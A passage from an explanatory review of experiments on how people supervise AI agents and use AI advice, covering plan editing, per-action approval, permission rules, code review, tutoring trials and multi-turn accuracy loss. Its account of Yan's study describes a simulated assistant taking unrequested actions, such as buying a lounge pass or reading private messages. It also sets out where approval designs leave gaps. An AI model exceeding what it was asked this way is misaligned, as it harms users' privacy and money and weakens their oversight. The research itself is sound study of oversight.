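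Zhang and Reicherts describe an experiment that used this ability. Participants chose investment funds to suit a given investor. One version of the AI recommended a set of funds with short explanations. The other asked participants to write down their own plan and reasons, then added feedback to what they had written. With feedback, participants made fewer trades and had slightly better diversified portfolios. They also seemed to feel more responsible for their decisions, whereas with recommendations they tended to blame the AI for results they didn't like.

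Participants were evenly split over which version they preferred. Recommendations gave them more new ideas and were easier to act on. Some found writing out their reasons useful, but it took effort, and they had sometimes settled on a plan before the feedback arrived. Zhang and Reicherts think the best time to help is when someone has a rough idea but is still weighing it up.

The flight experiments also tested pilots alone, although airliners normally have two. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation, since cooperation between the two pilots is fundamental to airline operations. But testing pilots alone makes their experiment more like ordinary chatbot use, where there is often no colleague to question the answer.

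A more serious difference is that each pilot used the tool in only one session, which lasted three hours in the 1994 experiment and about 90 minutes in the later one. Zhang and Reicherts report that in another of their studies, people became more overreliant on an AI's recommendations with repeated use, even when the sessions were short and spread out. People who use a language model every day may therefore accept bad plans more often than the pilots did.

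## Experiments with people supervising language-model agents

The pilots in the flight-planning experiments chose a route and never had to see how it turned out. A person supervising an agent can change the plan before the work starts, check actions during it, or review the result at the end. Researchers have tested all three, often with agents whose mistakes they had chosen in advance so that every participant would face the same ones. The results are therefore better evidence about how people supervise agents than about how often current agents fail.

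### Editing the plan and supervising the actions

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, recruited 347 people online and gave them an agent for six everyday tasks. They analyzed data from the 248 people who remained after exclusions for reasons such as failing an attention check. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a single action, such as a payment. The actions were simulated, so no money moved, but participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

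About half the participants could edit the plan before the agent started, by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps, while the others had to use it unchanged. Separately, about half the participants supervised the agent's actions and could accept each one before it ran, ask for a different one or specify one themselves. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people, who did both, one or neither. Editing resembles plan approval and supervising resembles step approval, except that participants could also correct what the agent proposed.

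On average, the agent got the right result in 54% of tasks when people neither edited its plans nor supervised its actions, 53% when they only supervised actions, 47% when they only edited plans and 56% when they did both. The overall differences weren't statistically significant, but these averages include both tasks where people's involvement improved the results and tasks where it made them worse.

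| Task | Agent's original plan | Neither | Supervised actions | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3. Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

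The currency task required two transactions, but the plan put both in one step. The agent turned each step into one action, so it always left one out. People who could edit the plan could split the step, though few got the right result. People who only supervised actions never got it, because they could correct an action but not add one. An administrator who approves the database move one command at a time has the same problem, because the agent will never ask her to approve a backup that the plan leaves out.

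Editing also made good plans worse. He and colleagues rated every plan from 1 to 5, and the three plans that started at 5 averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. On the alarm task, this led to significantly fewer correct results. On the flight and trip tasks, the results weren't significantly different.

The trip to Japan shows how supervising an agent's actions can help even when the plan is correct. While carrying out the plan, the agent had to choose one of several suggested itineraries, and it usually chose one that didn't match the request. Nobody could have seen that choice in the plan. Supervision raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who hadn't edited the plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who had. More than three quarters of the supervisors still ended up with the wrong trip.

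Across all four groups, the agent got the wrong result in about a third of the tasks that had a top-rated plan, usually because it filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a usable action. Even a reviewer who approves only perfect plans can't prevent these mistakes.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who supervised actions changed at least one action. But people who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while supervising actions took more effort and left people less satisfied with their own performance. The group that did both needed about ten minutes more in a study meant to last half an hour.

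The comparison may even make editing look slightly better than it was, because He and colleagues excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. All four must have been able to edit the plans, since only one of the original plans was rated that low.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old when the study appeared. A current agent would probably not put two transactions in a step that allows only one, so these success rates are out of date. The finding that people damage good plans may matter more as agents improve, because people editing the plans will have fewer faults to fix and more correct plans to damage.

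### Plans that look right

Before the agent started, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted an answer as correct if the person trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted any other. On the three tasks with flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of people answered correctly, depending on the task and the group. On the other three tasks, 75% to 97% did.

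Each group averaged 50% or 51% across the six tasks. Since half of the original plans were flawed, someone who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 50%. Being able to edit the plan didn't improve people's judgement, and on the alarm task it made it significantly worse, probably because some people had damaged the plan and still trusted it.

He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they seemed plausible, with a clear structure that covered most of what the task required. One participant found planning difficult and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". Cocoa's users, who were working on their own research questions, also accepted most of what the agent proposed. In the laboratory study, Feng and colleagues counted edits to 28 of 86 steps. Those users may have been right to leave the rest alone, because nobody had planted errors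 in their plans.

The lowest figures in the experiment make people's judgment look worse than it was. The plan for paying the credit card bill counted as flawed, but the agent got the right result from it 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so participants had some reason to expect it to work. The currency plan never worked as written, so trusting it was a mistake, yet among the people who couldn't edit it, only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted it.

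The measure also counts trust in the Japan plan as correct, and 81% of the people who couldn't edit that plan trusted it. The plan was right, but without supervision it led to the wrong trip 94% of the time. Even after seeing the outcome, more than half of the people who neither edited nor supervised still trusted the agent's work on a trip that didn't match the request.

People make similar mistakes when they review finished work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, showed 12 employees of a technology company the results of tasks that Magentic-UI had already completed, using the model GPT-4o. The participants had to decide whether each answer was correct. They saw one of three summaries, with screenshots as evidence:

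- A flowchart of the agent's actions. People recognised 39% of wrong answers.
- A written explanation with links to the evidence. People recognised 52%.
- A list of the task's requirements, with ticks for those the agent had met, and of the assumptions it had made. People recognised 65%.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this judgement because it showed a sensible sequence of actions but not whether each one had worked. The ranking is tentative because each summary came with different questions and the researchers prepared the summaries by hand. The list also took longer to review than the other two, and some people found it hard to follow without seeing the process.

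People who have seen an agent's plan can still miss a small assumption the agent makes while carrying it out. In another part of the same research, people used Magentic-UI to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer. Checking the plan beforehand might not have helped, because a reasonable step such as "find the ticket prices" wouldn't show that the agent would estimate one.

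A list of assumptions might therefore help the administrator more than a longer plan. The step "Copy the customer table" sounds complete, so she may not think to check how the databases store accented letters unless the plan adds "Assumes that both databases store accented letters in the same way." The AI can add that note only if it has identified the assumption.

### How many decisions to ask for

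Asking for approval of every action takes time, so developers look for ways to have agents ask less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements in an experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

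One group approved or refused every action. For another, a language model had screened the actions beforehand, allowing eight and referring ten to the person. Members of the last group set rules before the day began. They chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask first or was forbidden to act when spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

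| | Approve every action | Model screens actions | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval, per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, they blocked reliably fewer than with approval of each action, but not reliably fewer than with screening by a model. Yan recruited some of the rules group later than everyone else, but the result was similar without them.

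The rules had little effect because participants rarely used them to settle decisions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they usually said yes. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group.

The rules group also approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. They may have felt that their rules were protecting them, but the experiment can't test that. The two percentages cover somewhat different decisions, because the rules group saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask".

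People who set rules in advance, like people who approve a plan before step 1, don't know what will come up. A rule of "never" for private data would have blocked every unrequested look at bank records and messages without preventing anything needed that day. But only 10 of 35 people chose it, and 23 chose "ask". When the assistant asked permission to do something a participant had earlier said it should never do, the participant allowed it in 24 of 56 cases.

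Unrequested actions can be welcome. Among people who had to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many would consider helpful. Excluding that call, the share of unrequested actions they allowed drops from 40% to about 32%. No real money or messages were at stake, so they may also have been less careful than people are in daily use.

Using a model to decide which actions need a person's approval looks promising, since it blocked nearly as much as requiring approval for every action, with just over half as many approval requests. But this model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person. If a screening model had allowed the purchase of a lounge pass without referring it, the person would have had no chance to refuse.

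The timing of the requests matters as well as their number. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle. When it went wrong late, the checks made the task take 4.5% longer. This fits Luo and Ding's argument for reviewing early, at least for work that people can redo.

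Each intermediate check also took 38% less time than a single check at the end, because people had fewer steps to look back over, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks. However, the agent was simulated. The experiment shows that a few checks can be better than one, but no group approved every step, so it doesn't show whether a few checks are better than step approval.

People may misjudge where checks are needed. Participants told Zhou and colleagues that trivial tasks such as filling a shopping cart needed little supervision. Yet the simulated agent's error rate per step was highest on the shopping task, at 12.5%, compared with 9% for editing images and 7% for a cooking game.

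None of these experiments compares plan approval, step approval and selective checkpoints using a current agent that makes its own mistakes. The study by He and colleagues came closest to comparing plan approval with step approval, but it used an old model, and Yan used a scripted agent.

### What people do at a checkpoint

When an agent stops for a review, the person still has to find any faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what 36 people did as they reviewed short Python programs from a coding agent. Each person reviewed six programs, of which two were correct, two had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and two had a silent fault that the check didn't detect. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

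Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a usable result. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Very few simply accepted the program. The table shows how far they got.

| What the participant did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Looked further than the automatic check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
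| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without following this path. Most of the losses came between the first two rows, when people checked something that couldn't have revealed the fault. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

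In the database move, recounting the records at step 10 is like rerunning the supplied example, and opening the record of a customer with an accented name is like testing a refund. If the instruction at a checkpoint is just "review the copy", the administrator must work out which of these checks to do.

Some people asked the agent to check its own code or write tests. This can help only if they understand what the tests leave out. One participant asked the agent to handle unusual cases and did little more. Another noticed that the supplied example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, tried an input that did, and found a fault.

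People who knew more about programming fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did, so experience of delegating work doesn't seem to teach people how to check it.

Halfway through, participants saw the results of their first three programs, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of them recognised the fault when their checks revealed it, though they looked beyond the automatic check no more often than before. Practice could explain part of this improvement, but one participant described becoming suspicious after failing a task that had seemed to go well. In ordinary work, people often never learn about the faults they missed.

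Visible failures also made people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task in which the automatic check had failed, but 1 of 11 when there was a correct program in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds more widely, it is a problem for step approval, because an agent that is usually right gives its supervisor a long series of successes before each mistake. The administrator would then be less alert at step 15 if the previous 14 steps had gone smoothly.

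The programs were short, and the researchers put the faults in deliberately. Some faults were much harder to find than others, with success rates ranging from 8% to 75% by task. The overall figure of 28 out of 71 therefore depends on which faults the researchers chose, and it isn't an estimate of how many errors programmers miss at work.

### Feeling in control

Many studies judge a design by asking people how much control they felt. An early example is *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024), which compared three ways for 18 analysts to work with an AI. The "Stepwise" version handled one part of the problem at a time and showed the AI's assumptions and code for each part. The "Phasewise" version laid out the whole task as a set of assumptions, a plan and the code. The third version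 was an ordinary chat.

Participants felt significantly more in control with both new versions than with chat, and found it easier to intervene, correct the AI and verify its work. But they didn't complete more tasks or finish sooner. People seem to value being able to steer, whether they see the whole plan or one step at a time. Both versions let people edit the AI's assumptions directly, which may explain the greater sense of control. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 15 people analysing data with ChatGPT used 36 of their 301 messages to correct assumptions, and some wanted an undo button.

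Yan's participants also reported similar levels of control under all three arrangements, although those who set rules allowed many more unrequested actions. In a sense the rule-setters did have control, because they had approved most of those actions. The rating measures only whether people feel that decisions are theirs, and they can feel this without noticing what they are deciding.

After testing the three summaries, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tried it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected, but the rise in misplaced confidence is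 a reason not to judge such a display by speed or user ratings.

Simply reporting progress can also raise trust. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) had 45 people use a voice assistant in a mock-up car, both while parked and while keeping a simulated car in its lane. One version of the assistant announced its planned steps and intermediate results, such as finding a contact's address and adding a charging stop. The other acknowledged the request and then stayed silent until it had finished.

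The announcements made the assistant seem much faster, with an effect of about one standard deviation. They also improved the experience (0.54) and trust (0.38), and slightly reduced the effort people reported (by 0.26), even while driving. These benefits are a good reason to keep users informed while they wait. But the participants had no decisions to approve, and Kirmayr and colleagues didn't measure whether they noticed errors. A driver who hears "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts" could catch a wrong name early, or just feel reassured.

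In interviews, participants wanted detailed reports at first, shorter ones once the assistant had proved reliable, and detailed ones again for unfamiliar or important requests. This would spare people a lot of needless listening. But it would also give them less information when a run of successes may have made them less attentive, and it relies on the assistant recognising which requests are important.

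In the experiment by He and colleagues, more involvement went with less confidence. People who edited plans were less confident in the plans, and people who supervised actions were less confident in the agent's execution. The group that did neither was the most confident. The lower confidence could have been useful if people had mainly doubted the bad plans, but they were no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

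The experiments therefore disagree about whether involvement makes people feel surer, but they agree that the feeling is a poor guide to whether people catch errors. People's behavior was a better guide. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't, though some of the difference must be the time spent on the repair itself. When they fixed the fault, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

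One kind of self-rating, how thorough participants said they had been, was somewhat informative, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent fault and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points out of 5 higher on the task they got right. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't check more than others. Asking the administrator how sure she is before the deletion at step 15 would therefore reveal little compared with asking which customer records she has opened.

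## Trials of advice that people carry out themselves

In those experiments an agent did the work and people checked it. People who carry out an AI's advice themselves may also learn from the work, but they can finish a job without learning anything. An administrator who pastes in an AI's commands could finish the database move and be no better prepared to do the next one or to judge the next plan. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who knew more about programming repaired more of the silent faults.

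### Answers and hints in maths lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The Hechinger Report describes the procedure. Teachers first went over a maths topic the class had already studied. The researchers then randomly assigned whole classrooms to practise with an ordinary chatbot, a tutor version of it that gave hints and withheld the answer, or no AI. Afterwards everyone took a test without AI. Students went through this cycle four times, with a new topic and 90 minutes of practice each time.

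| Help during practice | Practice problems | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

The percentages are relative to the students who practised without AI. Practice scores were a poor guide to learning. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the students with the tutor did far better in practice than anyone else, but on the test they matched those who had practised without AI.

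Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Suppose a student can't yet multiply out brackets and has to solve 3(x − 2) = 12. If the chatbot supplies x = 6, the student gets the mark but still can't multiply out brackets. If it gives a hint to start with the brackets, the student still has to multiply them out.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hints, because the tutor version also had guidance from teachers about the problems, which may have made its help more accurate. Hints also differ from step-by-step guidance. An AI that gives one finished command at a time leaves the administrator as little to work out as a list of 20 commands does.

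Later findings are more mixed. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford updated their review of research on AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers they had collected, 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect. The team concluded that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand material than students who have it produce their work, though neither use helps consistently. Schwartz (2026), who covered the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, stressed that even the promising uses had caveats. Most of the newer studies involve college students, so they are weaker evidence about schools like those in Turkey.

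One trial found that an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), US undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and had a smaller lead a week later. The gains lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. But students chose how to use the AI, so those who used it as a tutor may simply have been keener to learn.

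### When a full explanation teaches more than a hint

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* that hints can also be the worse choice. They gave 199 US college students 13 exercises on using pictures and text together in teaching materials, and GPT-5 commented on each answer. One group immediately saw the correct answer with an explanation. The other first received encouragement and a hint, and saw the answer and explanation only if they kept struggling.

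On a test the same day, students who saw full answers scored 11.24 out of 20 and those who got hints first scored 10.40, after adjustment for prior knowledge. The difference is modest but statistically significant. Students who got hints felt more encouraged and more independent, and reported more mental effort. They also submitted three or more answers on more of the exercises, and students who did this frequently tended to score lower, perhaps because they were guessing.

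Part of the difference may come from what students saw after getting an exercise right the first time. The full-answer group still read an explanation of why the answer was correct, while the hints group got praise and some general advice. The full-answer group therefore probably read more explanations.

One possible reason full answers helped here but did harm in Turkey is that Cao and colleagues showed people an answer only after they had submitted an attempt, while the Turkish students could ask the chatbot straight away. That would fit the "crutch" explanation. But Walker and colleagues also cite research in which making college students try first had no significant benefit, so the order may matter less than it seems.

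The learner's prior knowledge probably matters too. Cao and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Heckler and Mikula in which full explanations especially helped students who knew little about the subject. A first-time administrator would get little from the hint "think about character encoding" because she wouldn't know how to act on it. A worked example could show her an accented name in the old database, the garbled version in the new one and the setting that prevents the damage. She could then look for the same fault in other tables.

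*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who got ChatGPT's help with maths problems had a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. This is further evidence that explanations can teach, but the experiment didn't compare explanations with partial hints.

How much this matters depends on whether the person will do the job again. If the administrator expects to move only one database in her career, it is sensible to ask for finished commands. If she moves one every quarter, she could have the AI explain a full example the first time and give her only hints later. Even then, the live database is a bad place to learn from mistakes, so she could practise the deletion on a test database first.

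### Health advice

Many people who ask an AI about their health want to know what to do next rather than to learn medicine. *CARE-Bench (2026)*, which presents a test of medical advice to patients, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

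The advice people get may be wrong. *CARE-Bench* cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, a consumer product. ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that needed only care at home.

Even a reply with no errors can be hard to act on. In an example from *CARE-Bench*, someone mentions dizziness without giving details, and the reply combines self-care advice, a list of reasons to seek urgent care, and a request for more information. Because the reply tries to cover every possibility at once, the patient has to work out which part applies now. An AI guiding step by step could ask about the warning signs first and then recommend one thing.

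Patients also have difficulty noticing a mistake because, as *What's the Difference? (2026)* points out, people without medical training have few independent ways to check a recommendation. A pilot who doubts a suggested airport can check the weather and the fuel, but someone with chest pain may have nothing comparable to check.

A conversation gives the AI a chance to learn more about the person before it recommends anything, but people may not tell it much. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent (2025)* reports a randomised trial in which some participants read a single AI-written message and others talked to a chatbot. Those who talked to the chatbot typed 88 words on average, while the chatbot wrote 1,226. People might type more about their own symptoms, since a diagnosis requires more personal details than screening advice does,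 but a patient who types only 88 words could easily leave out an important detail.

Answer quality may also drop as the conversation goes on. *ThReadMed-QA (2026)* tested models on series of questions from real patients and scored the answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on the opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups. Claude Haiku fell from 72.3 to 51.9, and then to 47.3 on the second follow-ups. A patient impressed by the first answer might therefore trust later ones too much.

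But follow-up questions could simply be harder, because patients tend to ask about whatever the first answer left unclear. To find out whether the conversation itself does harm, researchers have to give a model the same task twice, once in a single message and once over several turns.

### The same request, whole or in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), one of the outstanding papers at ICLR 2026, tested 15 models on 600 tasks, including programming, database queries, maths and summaries. In one condition, the model received the whole request in a single message. In another, a second model played the user and revealed the request one piece at a time.

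In one task, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. Laban and colleagues split this problem into pieces and list the melting last. A model that answers before it receives that piece will give three hours, and must then abandon that answer to reach the correct one, five hours.

Every model did worse when the request came in pieces, with performance 39% lower on average. When models received all the pieces together as a list, they achieved 95.1% of their normal score, so the wording wasn't the main problem. In a smaller test with two models, splitting a request into just two messages caused problems.

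Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times to see whether giving a request in pieces made models less able or less dependable. They compared a model's score near the top of its range (the 90th percentile) with its score near the bottom (the 10th). The top score fell by only 16%, but the gap between top and bottom more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied much more from one attempt to the next.

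The transcripts suggest several reasons. Models filled gaps with assumptions, proposed full answers too early, and kept relying on those answers after new facts had contradicted them. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected the ones in between. Longer replies made things worse, probably because they contained more assumptions.

On four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it got the whole request at once and 59.1% when it got the request in pieces over several messages. Repeating the pieces recovered only part of the difference. A final message restating every piece raised the score to 76.6%, while restating all the earlier pieces in every message raised it to 65.3%.

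This is probably the main disadvantage of incremental help, but the test only partly matches step-by-step guidance. The simulated user knew everything at the start and held it back, whereas the administrator can't tell the AI at step 1 what the record count will be at step 10. She could still say in her first message which applications use the database, which languages her customers write in and when the warehouse is open, and then ask for one step at a time.

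The simulated user also revealed exactly one fact per message, which few people do, and this may make the loss look larger than it usually is. But the simulated user always supplied every necessary fact in the end and never wandered off the subject, so Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse.

### Whether newer models still lose track

Newer models still have the problem. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. Results improved most in Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

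*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including several from 2026, on 414 tasks adapted from the earlier test. The models averaged 91.7% accuracy when the whole task was in one message and 55.4% when it was spread over several. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the newer models got right with one message and with several.

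| Model | Maths | Programming | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 → 77 | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 → 73 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 → 65 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 56 | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |

Some of these models now have almost no problem with programming, which suggests that developers can train the weakness away. The results for database queries look odd, though, because five of the eight models scored 42% or 43% in conversation despite large differences in size and ability. Part of the drop on those tasks may come from how the test splits or scores them.

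Another comparison suggests that the set-up matters. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-5.6 Luna and found an average loss of about 14 points out of 100, while Chen and colleagues' figures for it work out at about 30. Li and colleagues included two more kinds of task, but even if the model lost nothing on those, its average loss on the other four would be about 21 points, still below 30. Both tests show a real loss, but its size is uncertain. Neither test included the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

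Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of users asking questions or changing their minds. When the simulated user asked two clarifying questions that changed nothing about the task, average accuracy fell by another 4.4 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash dropped from 99% to 68% on programming. Asking questions to understand a plan before following it can therefore make the later advice slightly worse.

Proposing a change and then deciding against it did more harm, lowering accuracy by 8.1 points compared with an uninterrupted conversation. In about 60% of the new errors, the final answer contained the rejected idea. Suppose the administrator asks whether the AI could delete the old copy on Sunday, then decides to keep it for a month. A later instruction might still assume the Sunday deletion. Before step 15, it would help to have the AI restate what they have agreed so that she can correct the list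 herself.

The models' own earlier replies cause part of the problem. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 22 points for tool calls but fell by 13 for programming, where earlier drafts are presumably useful. The average gain was only about 3 points. Deleting the earlier replies would be a crude remedy, because it also removes things the model needs.

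### Holding back an answer until the facts are in

If early guesses cause much of the damage, a model could wait to answer. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL (2026)* describes training that rewards a model for correct answers and for declining questions it can't yet answer. This training raised performance on the split tasks from 62.6% to 75.1%. The model's score for judging when to hold back rose from 33.5% to 73.4%.

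*Found in Conversation (2026)* reports a larger gain for Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's small 2024 model. Training raised its accuracy on split tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%. The model learned to wait before answering, but it also learned to make its final answer resemble the one it would have given to a single complete message, so waiting may not explain the whole gain.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models can do these tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. They report that a method aimed at this misunderstanding reduces the loss considerably. The training results fit that view, since a small model improved so much with its own one-message answers as the guide.

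The simulated users in these tests supplied every missing fact without being asked, so the AI only had to wait. A good advisor also has to ask questions. A real administrator might never mention that some delivery notes contain accented letters, since she has no reason to think it matters. If the AI doesn't ask which languages the notes are in, it won't find out before the deletion. It will only think to ask if it knows that accented letters often cause trouble, and training a model to hold back an answer doesn't necessarily teach it which question to ask.

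Questions also take the person's time, so an advisor should prefer those whose answers would change the next step. Under Horvitz's rule, it is worth asking about languages before the copying at step 8, even if trouble is unlikely, because the question takes seconds and redoing a bad copy takes hours.

### Practical jobs and advice that lasts for weeks

The learning experiments scored tests and the conversation experiments scored final answers, but in cooking, repairs or assembly, people can also damage what they are working on. To compare full instructions with one step at a time in these tasks, researchers would need to record the errors people make, how long they take and how well they recover from errors, because a format could improve one of these and worsen another. For example, when someone assembles a bookcase, seeing all the instructions might keep them from fitting a panel backwards,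 while getting one step at a time might help them notice a split panel sooner.

Short timescales also limit what these trials can show. The practice sessions in Turkey lasted 90 minutes, Cao and colleagues tested their students on the same day, and Contractor and Reyes followed theirs for a week. Walker and colleagues conclude that research doesn't yet show whether AI tools can produce long-term gains in learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students (2025)*, which reports a trial in UK classrooms, recommends giving each student one kind of help throughout a study, following students for several months and using outside exams.

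Usage data cover longer periods but can't show what caused a change. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) examined ten years of records from an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that involve interactive graphs. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on the word problems fell by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high-school students, with no detectable change among the youngest, in Grade 5. Walker and colleagues describe a similar study in which students also did worse on word problems in supervised tests. Students were probably skipping the practice, but nobody assigned them to use AI or not, and other parts of their schooling changed over those years.

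A single session can't fully test advice about exercise, medication or a long repair. People may stop following the plan, forget to report that something has changed, or return to a conversation so long that the AI has lost track of what they decided. They may also check the AI's advice less as they get used to it, as Zhang and Reicherts found with repeated use of recommendations. A trial that ends after an hour would miss these problems, and would probably favour a complete plan because the plan would have little time to go out of date.

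One longer experiment comes close to comparing a complete plan with step-by-step guidance. In a study by Chung and colleagues that the Stanford review includes, 770 Taiwanese high-school students took a five-month Python course with the same AI tutor. Some did the exercises in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the others, the system chose exercises based on how each student had been working. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a certification test taken without help, a small but useful gain, possibly because the students were more engaged. Beginners benefited most. Exercises in a course can be done in many different orders, but in a database move the data has to be copied before the switch, so an AI that adapts to results has fewer safe ways to rearrange the work.

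## Records of how people supervise agents in daily use

Coding agents log each request for permission and the person's answer. These logs record how people supervise agents in daily work, where they, rather than researchers, decide how much to see and when to choose. The logs cover far more people than any experiment, but most of those people are writing software, and the largest collections belong to companies that sell the agents.

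### What products ask people to approve

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen could pause during a task to ask a person for approval, but what needed approval varied by product.

| What the person approves | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each command | Manus, and Claude Code by default at the time | One task can bring dozens of requests |
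| The plan | Devin, which asks again when the code is ready | The plan leaves out the detail of each action |
| Everything in a session | GitHub's Copilot CLI, as an option | One answer covers actions that the agent hasn't yet proposed |
| Actions that leave a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the agent works freely | OpenAI's Codex | Someone has to draw the boundary correctly |
| Actions that match a rule | Claude Code's list of blocked commands | The rule covers only what its author thought of |

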